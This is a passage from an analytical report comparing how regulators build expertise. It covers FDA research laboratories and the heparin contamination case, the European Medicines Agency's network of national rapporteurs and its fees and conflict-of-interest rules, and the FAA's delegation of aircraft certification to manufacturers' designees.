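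EU law began phasing in the floor in January 2025 at 50%. It is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief beyond that date. The PRA has scheduled the British version to start in January 2027.

Enforcing the floor takes little expertise, since a supervisor only has to compare two totals. But the floor treats a bank with safe loans the same as one that has understated its risk, and may encourage the safe bank to take on riskier business, since it gains nothing from being safer. The floor also depends on the standard risk weights being about right. A bank whose honest estimate is €90 billion could still report €72.5 billion without triggering the floor, so supervisors need backtests and investigators to check estimates above it.

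## The FDA's own research laboratories

A medicines regulator can analyse a sample of a drug if it has a laboratory and people who know what to look for. A bank supervisor who wants to check a trading model by its results has to wait for market outcomes. The FDA traces its origin to the Bureau of Chemistry, which dates from 1906. One of the bureau's earliest steps was to set up a food research laboratory, according to the Science Board Subcommittee on FDA Research, an advisory panel the agency created in 1996.

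### What the laboratories do

The FDA divides its work among centres, most of which oversee one kind of product. The FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007) gives the number of laboratory staff at four of them.

| Centre | Laboratory staff | Fellows | Visiting scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 54 | 19 | 11 |
| Biologics (such as vaccines, blood and gene therapies) | 343 | 77 | 0 |
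| Medical devices | 205 | 14 | 10 |
| Veterinary medicine | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The drug centre had the fewest laboratory staff, although it oversaw about 5,000 manufacturers and $275 billion in sales.

The National Center for Toxicological Research, which studies how substances harm the body, does research for the FDA's other centres but has served them unevenly. Of the 237 publications the FDA listed for it in fiscal year 2006, 117 related to drugs, three to biologics and two to medical devices. The Science Board wanted a rigorous review of the centre because other agencies funded and steered much of its research.

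The FDA's laboratories check companies' products, invent test methods, keep reviewers' knowledge current and help the agency attract scientists. Checking products is mostly routine work that needs careful technicians but little original research. A division of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) tests batches of licensed products to confirm that they meet their specifications. It also prepares reference materials, such as flu antigens for measuring the strength of vaccines, according to the FDA's *CBER's Research Scientists*.

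New kinds of products often need new tests. A company has little reason to develop a test that its rivals can use for free or that might reveal a fault in its own product. FDA scientists developed standards for detecting West Nile virus in donated blood and test methods for pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in a patient's blood. Their measurements of machines that break up urinary stones with shock waves went into FDA guidance and eventually led to two international standards.

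### How contaminated heparin passed its test

Heparin prevents blood from clotting, and manufacturers purify it from the intestines of pigs and cattle. Between late 2007 and early 2008, hundreds of patients given heparin, many of them on kidney dialysis, had reactions that resembled anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic response. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* describes the symptoms as a drop in blood pressure, facial swelling and a racing heart. Manufacturers recalled heparin first in the United States and then in Europe.

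Estimates of the deaths differ. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* cites 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* reports more than 100 deaths in North America alone. A precise figure would be hard to establish because dialysis patients are often seriously ill and some might have died anyway.

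The contaminated batches had passed the standard quality test, which compared how strongly a sample and a known control slowed clotting. The test relied on contamination making a sample weaker. If a supplier replaces a fifth of the heparin with an inert powder, the batch loses a fifth of its strength and fails. But the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), also slows clotting, so it hid much of the loss.

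Chemists had to examine the structure of the molecules to find the contaminant in heparin, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). They used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which places a sample in a magnetic field and records how its atoms respond to radio waves. The response depends on the molecules' structure, and OSCS adds a signal that pure heparin lacks. They also used capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field. Many laboratories, including the FDA's, worked on the problem. By June 2008 Guerrini and colleagues had identified OSCS as the main contaminant, according to *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*. Because OSCS does not occur in nature, chemists concluded that someone had added it deliberately.

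Finding OSCS in the vials did not prove that it had harmed anyone, but biologists then showed how it could. OSCS sets off reactions in blood that release bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* reports that OSCS caused a marked drop in blood pressure in rats and pigs, and that a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented it.

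A new method protects patients only if manufacturers have to use it. A drug's official standard, its monograph, lists the tests each batch must pass. Heparin monographs now require tests of the drug's structure, including NMR, as well as the older test of its strength.

The heparin case is only modest evidence for in-house laboratories, because outside chemists did much of the work and the FDA had not recognised the weakness of the clotting test before patients fell ill. Like the SEC's staff in the Madoff case, the people testing heparin had been asking the wrong question. Still, an agency that must decide within days which batches to recall needs staff who can tell whether an outside laboratory's result is sound.

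Later work on the same contaminant showed how much even a good laboratory can miss. In Brazil, researchers found OSCS in heparin used at their own hospital. It made up about 5% of the mass, yet none of their patients had reacted to it, so a regulator that waited for reports of harm would have missed it. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* traced the adulteration to the first steps of production, so a regulator that tests only finished drugs will find the problem late. The added substances also varied in structure, so a test for one known contaminant may miss the next.

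### Scientists who divide their time between research and review

Biologics usually come from living cells or organisms, and small changes in how a company makes them can change the product. For more than 75 years, CBER has therefore given much of the manufacturing review to scientists who also run experiments. These researcher-reviewers examine how a company makes a product, how it tests its quality and whether the evidence supports its approach, while other team members assess the clinical trials, toxicology and statistics. Elkins argues in *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits* that laboratory work gives reviewers a hands-on understanding of the techniques behind a company's data. For example, a scientist who grows viruses for gene therapy in the laboratory has probably seen a purity test fail, and knows how a company might overlook the failure.

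CBER has about 450 research scientists in groups under 65 principal investigators, compared with 420 staff and fellows in 2007. Most of them also review products, which takes up to about half of their time, according to FDA slides. Even if all 450 spent half their time on review, they would do the work of only 225 full-time reviewers. The centre is paying for at least 225 more salaries than review alone would require, plus about 150 laboratories, in return for new test methods and better-informed reviews.

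The FDA Science Board's *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017) called the researcher-reviewer model "extraordinarily effective" and said it helped CBER recruit and keep scientists. A biologist who wants to keep publishing may accept a government salary if the job comes with a laboratory, which the FDA's pay powers cannot provide. The outside experts based their review on written material, teleconferences with CBER's staff and a one-day visit. Their view carries some weight, but it does not show whether researcher-reviewers make fewer mistakes than full-time reviewers.

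They also found that research is likely to be among the first things to suffer when there is a deadline or an emergency, and recommended "protected time" for it. Research stopped for a while during Covid-19, when the laboratories closed for everything except essential work. A researcher-reviewer who has not done an experiment for two years has lost much of what justified combining the two roles.

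In the early 2000s, drug manufacturers complained that CBER took much longer than the drug centre to approve standard new therapies and too often refused them at the first attempt, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. But a former CBER division director warned that moving therapeutic biologics to the drug centre could make reviews longer, because staff there would do less research, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS*. Neither the manufacturers nor the former director was neutral, and slow reviews could also reflect harder products or reviewers who found more faults. By 2006 the drug centre was responsible for therapeutic proteins and monoclonal antibodies, so comparing similar products before and after the move could help settle the dispute, provided the comparison included safety problems as well as review times.

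Research can also create conflicts of interest. CBER's scientists collaborate with companies under formal agreements, and someone who has spent a year solving a technical problem with a firm may later find it hard to reject that firm's application. Full-time reviewers have fewer such ties. A researcher may favour a method she invented over an equally good one from a company. Every four years outside scientists visit each laboratory to judge its work, and an advisory committee can accept, amend or reject their report. This process guards against poor research, but the visitors do not examine whether the laboratory's scientists reviewed applications fairly.

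### The 2007 warning and the case for buying research elsewhere

In December 2006 the FDA's commissioner asked the Science Board, which advises him, whether the agency's science could support its work over the next decade. A panel of experts from industry, universities and government spent about a year on the question. It concluded that the FDA "cannot fulfill its mission" because its scientific base had eroded, it had too few scientists with the right skills, and its computer systems were obsolete.

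The FDA Science Board panel held that a regulator's scientists must know at least as much as the applicant, and that the FDA's scientists did not know enough about genetics. Companies had begun to submit genetic evidence about which patients would benefit from a drug, and the agency could not review it adequately without improvised outside help. The panel warned that poorly trained scientists tend to decide slowly, wrongly or not at all, which also hurts companies with good products. It also warned that judging staff by how fast they review applications could make drugs less safe. Carpenter and colleagues published their evidence on deadlines a few months later.

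The panel found the food and veterinary centres in the worst state, and made a possible exception to its finding for some drug and device reviews supported by industry fees. It mostly blamed a lack of money. Between 1988 and 2007 Congress passed more than 120 laws that gave the FDA new work, while the agency's appropriations paid for only 646 more employees, an increase of 9%. In a follow-up to Congress with the same title as the panel's report, Cassell (2008) asked for an extra $375 million in the first year and further increases of about $450 million in each of the next four. If each increase came on top of the last, the FDA's appropriation would have more than doubled from its 2007 level of $1.6 billion.

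The panel had good evidence that the FDA's duties had grown faster than its staff, but less evidence of how often weak science had led to wrong decisions. It also relied partly on the FDA's own account of what it lacked, and an agency that hopes for a larger budget has little reason to understate its needs.

Congress could also accept the panel's diagnosis and still send the research to universities or contract laboratories, which might do it more cheaply. The Science Board Subcommittee on FDA Research had considered this idea a decade earlier. Its members unanimously supported research inside the agency, and a majority "rejected as specious" the argument that outsiders could meet most or all of the FDA's needs at lower cost while also being prompt, competent and free of conflicts of interest. University scientists often depend on company grants, and contract laboratories want companies as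 customers. An agency with no researchers of its own would also struggle to choose an outside laboratory and judge the quality of its work.

The subcommittee could not determine exactly how much the FDA's own research cost, because the agency could not clearly identify what it spent on laboratory space. The subcommittee also called the research uneven in quality and in relevance to the agency's mission, and described its management as generally poor. A competent university laboratory might well have done some of it for less money.

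Neither panel wanted the FDA to do everything itself. The 2007 panel thought that running comprehensive in-house programmes in every new science was neither feasible nor economical. It proposed a group of at least 20 research scientists who would identify important new fields and work with outside centres. Universities could then do most of the exploratory research, and the FDA would keep enough scientists to choose the projects and check the results. Work that has to be quick or impartial, such as testing a suspect batch, is harder to contract out.

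Finn's *Research By FDA Scientists Faces Fiscal Setback* reports that drug companies' fees provided about $10 million a year for the research from 1992, until the companies won an agreement that ended the practice and eliminated dozens of research posts. A company can see the benefit of a prompt review, but a better test method helps its competitors just as much. Although an FDA official argued that the research benefited industry directly, the companies evidently did not value it enough to keep paying. An agency that relies on fees may therefore need separate public money for its laboratories.

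### The cuts of 2025 and the rehiring

The FDA had about 19,700 employees before the Trump administration began its firings, early retirements and paid resignations in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Ex-FDA workers warn Trump cuts will increase risk of food safety lapses in US* (2026). The agency lost more than 3,000 of them that year, or about 15%. The FDA said it had lost a fifth of its review staff, according to Gingery's *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (2026). In the last three months of 2025, the drug and biologics centres hired more people than before, but more people still left than joined.

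By mid-2026 the FDA was trying to hire about 2,200 people, including some who had recently left. About 600 were going through clearance or had completed it, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year's DOGE cuts*. (DOGE was the administration's cost-cutting programme.) The drug centre's acting director said that departures there had returned to their historical rate. In November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs and no confirmed commissioner, and a lawyer who follows it expected the shortages to last, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

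These figures show that the FDA lost review capacity and had regained only part of it by late 2026. They do not separate laboratory scientists from other staff, so the damage to the laboratories is less certain. CBER's count of about 450 research scientists appears beside figures for 2023, so it may describe the centre before the cuts.

Research at CBER has probably suffered even where no researcher left. Suppose a team of ten researcher-reviewers, who each spend half their time on review, loses two members while its review workload stays the same. The remaining eight each have a quarter more reviewing to do, so review takes up 62.5% of their time and research falls from 50% to 37.5%. The team's total research falls by 40%, although it has lost only 20% of its staff. CBER's acting head said it was lending experts from one team to another until it could fill the posts. This keeps reviews moving,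 but the Science Board expected emergencies of this kind to displace research.

Hiring can restore the number of staff faster than it restores their knowledge. Former employees can resume much of their old work as soon as they return, while a new scientist has to learn how the FDA reviews a product and may also need to build a laboratory group. David Kessler, a former commissioner, told a congressional hearing that the cuts would make it impossible to step up enforcement against illicit and counterfeit imports. He said that 80% of active drug ingredients come from China and India, according to RAPS. "Impossible" may be too strong, but the contaminated heparin also came from China, and experienced chemists needed months to identify the contaminant.

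## The European Medicines Agency's network of national assessors

The EMA had only 1,035 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*, and borrows most of its assessors from the national medicines agencies of the EU countries, Iceland and Norway. The FDA, by contrast, employs most of its medicine reviewers itself. The EMA's assessors keep their jobs at home, and the EMA pays their agencies for the work. Their regular employer is therefore another regulator, unlike that of a secondee from a bank, which has a stake in the rules.

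About 90% of medicines entering the EU market, mainly generics, go through national procedures instead of being assessed by the EMA. The EMA's centralised procedure leads to a single authorisation for the whole EU.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company has developed a new cancer drug. It tells the EMA when it intends to apply, and national agencies then say whether they want to lead the assessment or join a team. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), to which each EU country sends a member and an alternate, appoints the leaders six to seven months before the application arrives, according to the EMA's *Update on Rapporteur appointments*. Say it picks its Austrian member as rapporteur and its Swedish member as co-rapporteur. Each works with a team of assessors, as the Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, explains in *Finland as a rapporteur in the centralised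 marketing authorisation procedure (CP)*.

Unlike the savings institutions that had some choice of regulator, the company does not choose who assesses its drug. An Austrian agency that assessed the cancer drug leniently could therefore not expect the company to bring it the next one.

The EMA has up to 210 days for its assessment, not counting "clock stops", the periods when it waits for the company to answer questions. The EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* sets out the stages.

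| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 80 | Rapporteur and co-rapporteur deliver separate reports |
| 120 | CHMP sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops, usually for three months |
| 180 | CHMP lists the issues still outstanding, and the clock usually stops for another month |
| 210 | CHMP adopts its opinion |
| Up to 67 days later | European Commission decides |

The Austrian and Swedish teams read the same application and write their reports independently. The day-80 deadline comes from the EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), a template that is 109 pages long, including its guidance. Meanwhile, two members of a separate safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), assess the company's plan for managing the drug's risks after approval.

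All members of both committees receive the reports. Other CHMP members act as peer reviewers and check whether the two teams' reasoning is sound. If the Austrian team accepts a trial's main result and the Swedish team thinks too many patients dropped out, they must discuss the difference at a meeting with the reviewers. The teams' reports are then combined into one, which the full CHMP debates before sending its questions.

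Once the company has answered, the rapporteurs update the assessment and the CHMP usually asks a shorter set of questions. If it still has major objections after the second pause, it can call the company in to address them. The CHMP usually reaches its opinion by consensus. If members cannot agree, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the dissenters' names and reasons with its public report. Bank supervisors rarely give outsiders such a record of disagreement.

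A company would wait about 400 days if the EMA's procedure took all 210 days, the pauses (called clock stops) lasted four months and the Commission used its full 67 days. The average in 2025 was 421 days, according to the medicines chapter of the EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. Clock stops averaged 159 days. For medicines of major public-health interest, the EMA can shorten its own part from 210 days to 150.

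A company can ask the CHMP to re-examine its opinion. The committee then appoints a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who may consider only the evidence available the first time. In 2025 the CHMP recommended 104 medicines and rejected seven. One of the seven was Rezurock, a medicine for a transplant complication in which donor cells attack the patient's organs. The CHMP gave it a favourable opinion on re-examination in January 2026. Competent assessors can evidently reach different conclusions from the same data, though the reversal does not show which conclusion was right.

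### How the national agencies are paid

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, set the fee for a medicine with a new active substance at €865,200. The rapporteur's agency receives €272,200 of this, the co-rapporteur's €237,100 and the PRAC rapporteur's €25,500. National agencies therefore get 62% of the fee, and the EMA keeps about €330,000.

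The old fee for a new drug was at one point almost €287,000, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Raises Industry Fees*. Companies paid more if they applied for several strengths or forms of the drug, but the new fee covers them all, so the real increase is smaller than it looks.

The main change was from flat rates to cost-based fees, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council gives final green light to the overhaul of its fee system*. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise* reports that the EU's legislators also raised payments to national agencies to cover the full cost of their work for the EMA and help them keep qualified staff. Payments to these agencies rose by 33% in 2025, to €234.7 million, though some of the increase may reflect a larger workload rather than higher rates.

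An agency receives the same amount for the same job wherever it is. Its pay normally stays the same when a small company gets a discount, so it has no financial reason to avoid small companies' medicines. But €272,200 pays for more hours of work where salaries are low. An agency in an expensive city may lose money on a difficult application, while one in a cheaper city may be tempted to bid for more work than its experts can handle.

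About 91% of the EMA's income in 2025 came from fees and charges, which raises the same worry about dependence on industry as the FDA's user fees. The EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) forecasts €563 million from fees, compared with €409 million collected in 2024. National agencies earn this income only if the committee appoints them, which gives them a further reason to care about the volume of work. They also must plan their staffing months ahead, and a company that postpones its application can leave a team with nothing to assess.

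### Keeping assessors independent of companies

Assessors may have worked for a drug company, own its shares or have run its trials. The EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) describes how the agency checks for such interests. Experts submit a CV and a declaration of interests every year and whenever their interests change. A computer system assigns a level to the declaration, and EMA staff then decide what the expert may do in each procedure. The EMA publishes the declarations and CVs.

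In May 2025 the EMA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules to comply with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. Anyone who has worked for or advised a drug company, or been an investigator in its trials, now faces a standard three-year cooling-off period. An expert with a current interest in a product cannot help assess that product or its rivals for the same condition. The rules also apply to experts the EMA consults only occasionally.

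These restrictions can exclude the people who know most. If only a few doctors in Europe treat a rare disease, most of them may have worked on the trials of the new drug for it. The EMA can still hear such a doctor as an expert witness, who gives advice on specific issues. This is a sensible compromise if the assessors know enough to question the witness.

In 2025, the EMA checked the declarations of 934 new experts and found errors in 46. Fifteen of those 46 experts had left out a recent industry job, consultancy or trial role that appeared on their CV. Comparing declarations with CVs catches forgetful people but misses anyone who omits the same interest from both. The EMA also investigated two experts who had not declared interests that were incompatible with their work, including a current consultancy for a drug company. It concluded that neither had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

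Borrowing experts from regulators instead of companies reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them, because governments can also have a stake in a medicine. In 2020, some governments were paying for the development of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. The EMA's *Additional safeguards to be put in place for securing the robustness* (2020), a paper for the agency's board, proposed that a committee member from a government body with an interest in such a product should not lead its assessment.

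### How evenly countries share the work

The EMA's payments to each country give only a rough idea of who does the assessing, because an agency earns much less for assessing a generic than a new drug. The table shows 2025 payments in millions of euros. The second column of figures covers applications for new authorisations of human medicines, and the third covers the annual supervision of human and veterinary medicines already on the market.

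| Country | All work | New human medicines | Annual supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Netherlands | 26.4 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Sweden | 22.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| France | 18.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Austria | 14.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Ireland | 13.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Italy | 8.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Poland | 8.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Croatia | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Bulgaria | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cyprus | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

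Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Austria earned just over half of the payments for new human medicines, while Bulgaria, Cyprus and Luxembourg earned none. Population explains only part of the difference, since Sweden earned more than France with less than a sixth of France's population. No country earned more than about 14% of these payments, so the network does not depend on any single agency.

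Payments for annual supervision mostly reflect past appointments, while payments for new medicines reflect recent ones. Poland and Croatia earned relatively more from new medicines than from supervision, and Ireland earned relatively much less. This may mean that work is spreading to newer member states, but one year's figures are not enough to be sure.

The EMA has tried to spread the work through multinational teams, in which experts from several agencies share one assessment. One country might examine how the company makes the drug while another examines the clinical trials, so an agency with a few good chemists can contribute without having a specialist in everything. By early 2017, four years after the scheme began, all but two of the eligible countries had taken part, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug*. But the teams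 had worked on only about 10% of the applications submitted in 2015, and taking part in one assessment does not necessarily enable a country to lead a later one.

The fee regulation praises these teams but leaves the Commission and the EMA to work out whether the payment system needs to change to support them. The payments to Bulgaria and Cyprus suggest that some agencies still contribute very little. Medicines in their countries are no less safe as a result, because they go through the same EU-wide assessment as everyone else's, but these agencies' committee members have fewer colleagues at home to help them question a report from Germany or Sweden.

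### What happened when the British agency left

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was one of the busiest agencies in the network. After the UK decided to leave the EU, the EMA had to find new rapporteurs for the medicines the MHRA handled.

According to *Brexit*, an article on the GMP Compliance website, the existing co-rapporteur became the rapporteur for most new drugs. The same rule applied to biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. No national agency could gain more than ten medicines this way. The EMA gave generics to newer member states that had done little of this work and wanted more. Where possible, it kept medicines with the same active ingredient under one rapporteur.

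Apart from any errors it caught, the second assessment made it easier to replace the MHRA when it left, because another agency already knew each of these drugs in detail. If the EMA had used one assessor per drug, the successor would have had to learn each drug from its file.

Replacing the British assessors was harder. The EMA extended multinational teams to work on medicines after approval, partly to compensate for the expected loss of British expertise, according to Citeline's *EMA Multinational Assessment Teams Move Into Post-Authorization After Delay*. The transfer shows that the network could reassign responsibility in an orderly way, but not whether the new assessors were as good as the British ones. Comparing later safety problems in transferred and other medicines might help answer that.

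The EMA had to move from London to Amsterdam, and it remains responsible for the lease on its old offices until 2039. A subtenant pays the rent, but if those payments stopped, the EMA could owe an estimated €328 million, more than it paid all the national agencies in 2025.

The MHRA lost its part in EU assessments and the payments that went with it, but it kept using the EMA's work. The MHRA's *Applications for Community Marketing Authorisations pending on 1 January 2021* tells companies what to do about drugs that were partway through the EU procedure. If the CHMP had already recommended a drug, the company could ask the MHRA to decide in line with that opinion. The MHRA could then avoid a full assessment, but it no longer had a vote on the opinion it relied on.

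### Advisers who can be overruled

The FDA also uses outside scientists but gives them a much smaller job. Its staff review the whole application. For some drugs, the agency then asks an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss particular questions in public, usually for a day or two. The committee votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the result.

Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab early because they seemed likely to fail. The trials had the same design, but a later analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced.

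The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA had not asked its advisers to vote on that argument, and three of them resigned. In December 2021 the CHMP recommended that the EU refuse the drug, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following year.

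The FDA's argument had some merit. In 2025 the EMA recommended Kisunla, another drug that clears amyloid, but Kisunla's trial had also shown that it slowed patients' decline. The more serious problem with the 2021 decision is that the FDA consulted experts on one question and decided on another. An adviser who sees a drug for two days has little chance to anticipate such a change, whereas a rapporteur works on the application for months and helps decide what the committee asks.

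National assessors also have more power over the result than the FDA's advisers. They write the assessment, and their countries' committee members vote on the opinion, which the EMA's managers cannot replace with their own. The Commission makes the final decision and can legally depart from the committee's advice, but only openly. These arrangements don't guarantee a correct opinion, and one drug is far too little evidence to show that the European system makes better decisions than the American one.

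The EMA also occasionally consults scientific advisory groups, which answer specific questions, usually about how doctors would use a medicine, and report back to the committee. It consulted them ten times in 2025, down from 19 in 2022.

### Whether a second assessment is worth the money

The co-rapporteur's assessment of a new drug costs €237,100, more than a quarter of the company's fee. The argument for paying for a second team is that it may catch mistakes the first one misses. If each team has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a flaw in a trial, and the two chances are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25.

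In practice, the two teams' chances of missing a problem are related, because both have the same application and follow the same guidelines. The EMA is still running a pilot to make more systematic use of the patient-level data that FDA reviewers normally receive. If a company's summary hides a problem, two teams that read only the summary may both miss it, and better data might then help more than a second team.

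The second team may also do less work than the first. Agencies have begun to report the hours they spend, although the EMA warns that the sample is small and not fully representative. For changes such as a new use for an approved drug, rapporteurs averaged 277 hours across ten applications and co-rapporteurs 135 hours across three. Under the regulation, both receive €57,300 for adding a new use. If the difference in hours holds more widely, co-rapporteurs check the first assessment more than they repeat it, which may be enough for a modest change to a familiar drug.

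The EMA already saves money on generics, where a second opinion would add least, because the fee covers only one main assessor. For a new drug, the second assessment seems worth keeping. It costs little compared with developing the drug, it reveals disagreements before the committee decides, and it prepared another agency to take over when the British regulator left the network. The evidence for its value is still mostly indirect. A better test would be to count the serious objections that appeared in only one of the two day-80 reports, and how many of them remained after peer review.

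The EMA is also encouraging assessors to write reports together to save time. This could weaken the arrangement's main advantage if the teams start before each has reached its own view. Joint writing after day 80 would carry less risk.

### The pending reform of EU medicines law

The Commission proposed a broad reform of EU medicines law in 2023, and the EU's legislators provisionally agreed on it in December 2025. In June 2026 the EMA expected the new rules to apply from late 2028, and the existing procedure continues until then.

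The EMA's *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (2024) explains how the proposal would have changed the agency's use of outside experts. The CHMP would get more support from a pool of national experts and from working parties that combine several disciplines. Patients and healthcare professionals would have a stronger voice, and the committee could hold public hearings. These plans predate the final negotiations, so the agreed law may differ.

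A larger pool of experts could help small agencies, because a good statistician in a country that rarely leads an assessment could work on other countries' cases. It could also draw the best people away from national agencies that need them. The EMA filled 99.6% of its permanent staff posts in 2025, but its assessments depend more on whether the national agencies can fill theirs.

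## Delegating aircraft certification to the manufacturer

The EMA's assessors come from other regulators, but most of the people who check an aircraft's design for the FAA work for the company seeking approval. The US government has used private individuals to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present scheme.

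### An employee who acts for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a qualified private person, known as a designee. If a Boeing engineer with this authority decides that a strength calculation satisfies the regulations, her decision, called a finding of compliance, counts as if an FAA engineer had made it. While she does this work, she is a "representative of the Administrator" (the head of the FAA) and must follow the agency's policies. The FAA regards her as legally distinct from Boeing and independent of it in this role, although Boeing pays her salary and decides whether to promote her.

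The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and it denies that the scheme amounts to self-certification. That is legally correct, but in practice the difference between delegation and self-certification depends on how closely the FAA supervises its designees and whether it would notice a bad finding.

### One requirement, from plan to finding

US rules require, roughly, that a wing carry one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service without breaking, so a wing expected to carry at most 100 tonnes has to hold 150. The National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making*, part of a 1980 study, describes how a manufacturer and the FAA handled such a requirement at the time.

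Once the FAA and the company had settled the rules and how to show compliance, the company's engineers worked out the loads on the wing, designed a structure to carry them, calculated the margin of safety for each way it could fail, and confirmed the results with a test. Designees checked the reports along the way.

| Step | Who decided in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Which rules apply and which methods of analysis are acceptable | FAA |
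| Whether the detailed drawings and calculations comply | Mostly designees |
| Whether the proposed strength test is adequate | FAA |
| Whether the company carries out the main test properly | FAA staff, who watch it |
| Whether to issue the type certificate | FAA |

The FAA also kept the analyses of what happens when a part fails, the major flight tests, the flight manual, and any safety problems that appeared once the aircraft was in service.

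When a designee approves a report, an FAA engineer can examine all the data behind it, check a few calculations, or accept it at face value, according to *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) by the Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA's parent, the Department of Transportation. Under *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company's unit may now issue some approvals itself, but only after the FAA has made any findings it has reserved for itself, so this protects the public only if the FAA reserves the right findings.

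### From individual designees to company units

Under the older system, the manufacturer usually nominated a senior engineer with 15 to 20 years' experience, and an FAA regional director appointed them after checking their qualifications. The National Academies committee thought four things limited the conflict of interest: engineers' professional pride, the manufacturer's own need for a safe product, supervision by FAA staff, and the FAA's control of the most critical decisions. The last two worked only if the FAA's staff were good enough.

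The FAA had also delegated work to whole companies since the 1950s, but it still approved each person who did the work. The 2005 rule merged these schemes into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in November 2009. A company with an ODA sets up a unit of at least two people and writes a procedures manual for the FAA to approve. The company then trains the unit's members, audits their work, and must protect them from interference by the rest of the business.

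| | Individual designee | Member of an ODA unit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The FAA appoints, usually from the company's nominees | The company appoints, using a process the FAA has approved |
| Supervision | FAA engineers supervise the person | The company supervises the person, and the FAA audits the company |
| Contact with the FAA | Direct | Mainly through the unit, with a yearly visit and a fuller audit every two years |

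Boeing and other manufacturers had argued that the FAA should not review individual members at all, because the purpose was to oversee the company's system. The FAA replied that it would review them until a company had shown it could choose them well. Under its 2009 policy, this period was normally two years, after which the company could select members without the FAA's agreement.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found a case in which FAA engineers wanted a manufacturer to remove a unit member who had found that an aircraft's fuel system complied with the rules. They said he had ignored wording that made it clear the system did not comply. The manufacturer disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend him, during which he kept approving data for the FAA. The FAA had the power to remove him itself, but its guidance did not clearly explain how an office should use that power.

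FAA engineers also learned from supervising designees directly. An engineer who regularly discusses a new braking system with the designee responsible for it learns things that an audit of the company's procedures will miss, much as a resident examiner does inside a bank. One opponent of the 2005 rule predicted that overseeing company systems would weaken the FAA's technical scrutiny and eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that the change would free its staff for more critical work.

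The FAA has moved gradually from individual designees to ODAs. The number of individual engineering and manufacturing designees fell from 4,333 in May 2004 to 3,655 in November 2010. A new FAA order continues this move because managing organisations is "more efficient", according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA.

### How Europe divides the work

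EASA also relies on manufacturers' engineers but gives them a different legal status. A company that designs airliners needs a design organisation approval, which confirms that it has suitable staff, procedures and internal checks. Its engineers verify compliance on the company's behalf, and the company declares that the design meets the rules. EASA chooses what to check itself based on how novel and complex each part of the project is, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed before.

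An engineer at Airbus therefore doesn't have to represent the regulator and the company at once, which makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. In 2003 the US Congress required the FAA to introduce similar certificates for design organisations. But EASA still has to recognise which parts of a design are novel and which failures would be serious, so it needs expert staff as much as the FAA does.

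The FAA also tried to choose its checks by risk. From 2007, its engineers answered questions about how likely a company was to break the rules on a project and how bad the result would be, and a computer system turned the answers into a risk score from 1 to 5. The engineers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the system tended to rate projects as low risk even when a company had little experience with the design. The FAA withdrew the system for revision in August 2009.

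A second authority can expose a questionable judgement, as the EMA's co-rapporteur can. GAO's *Aircraft Certification*, a 1992 report on international standards, describes how the FAA and EASA's predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), interpreted an identically worded rule on engine explosions differently. The JAA concluded that Douglas had not done enough to limit the damage an explosion could cause to its MD-11 airliner. Douglas said that several such differences in interpretation had cost it $21 million. The report does not establish which authority was right, and some of the duplicated work was probably wasted.

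### The case for delegation and what it assumes

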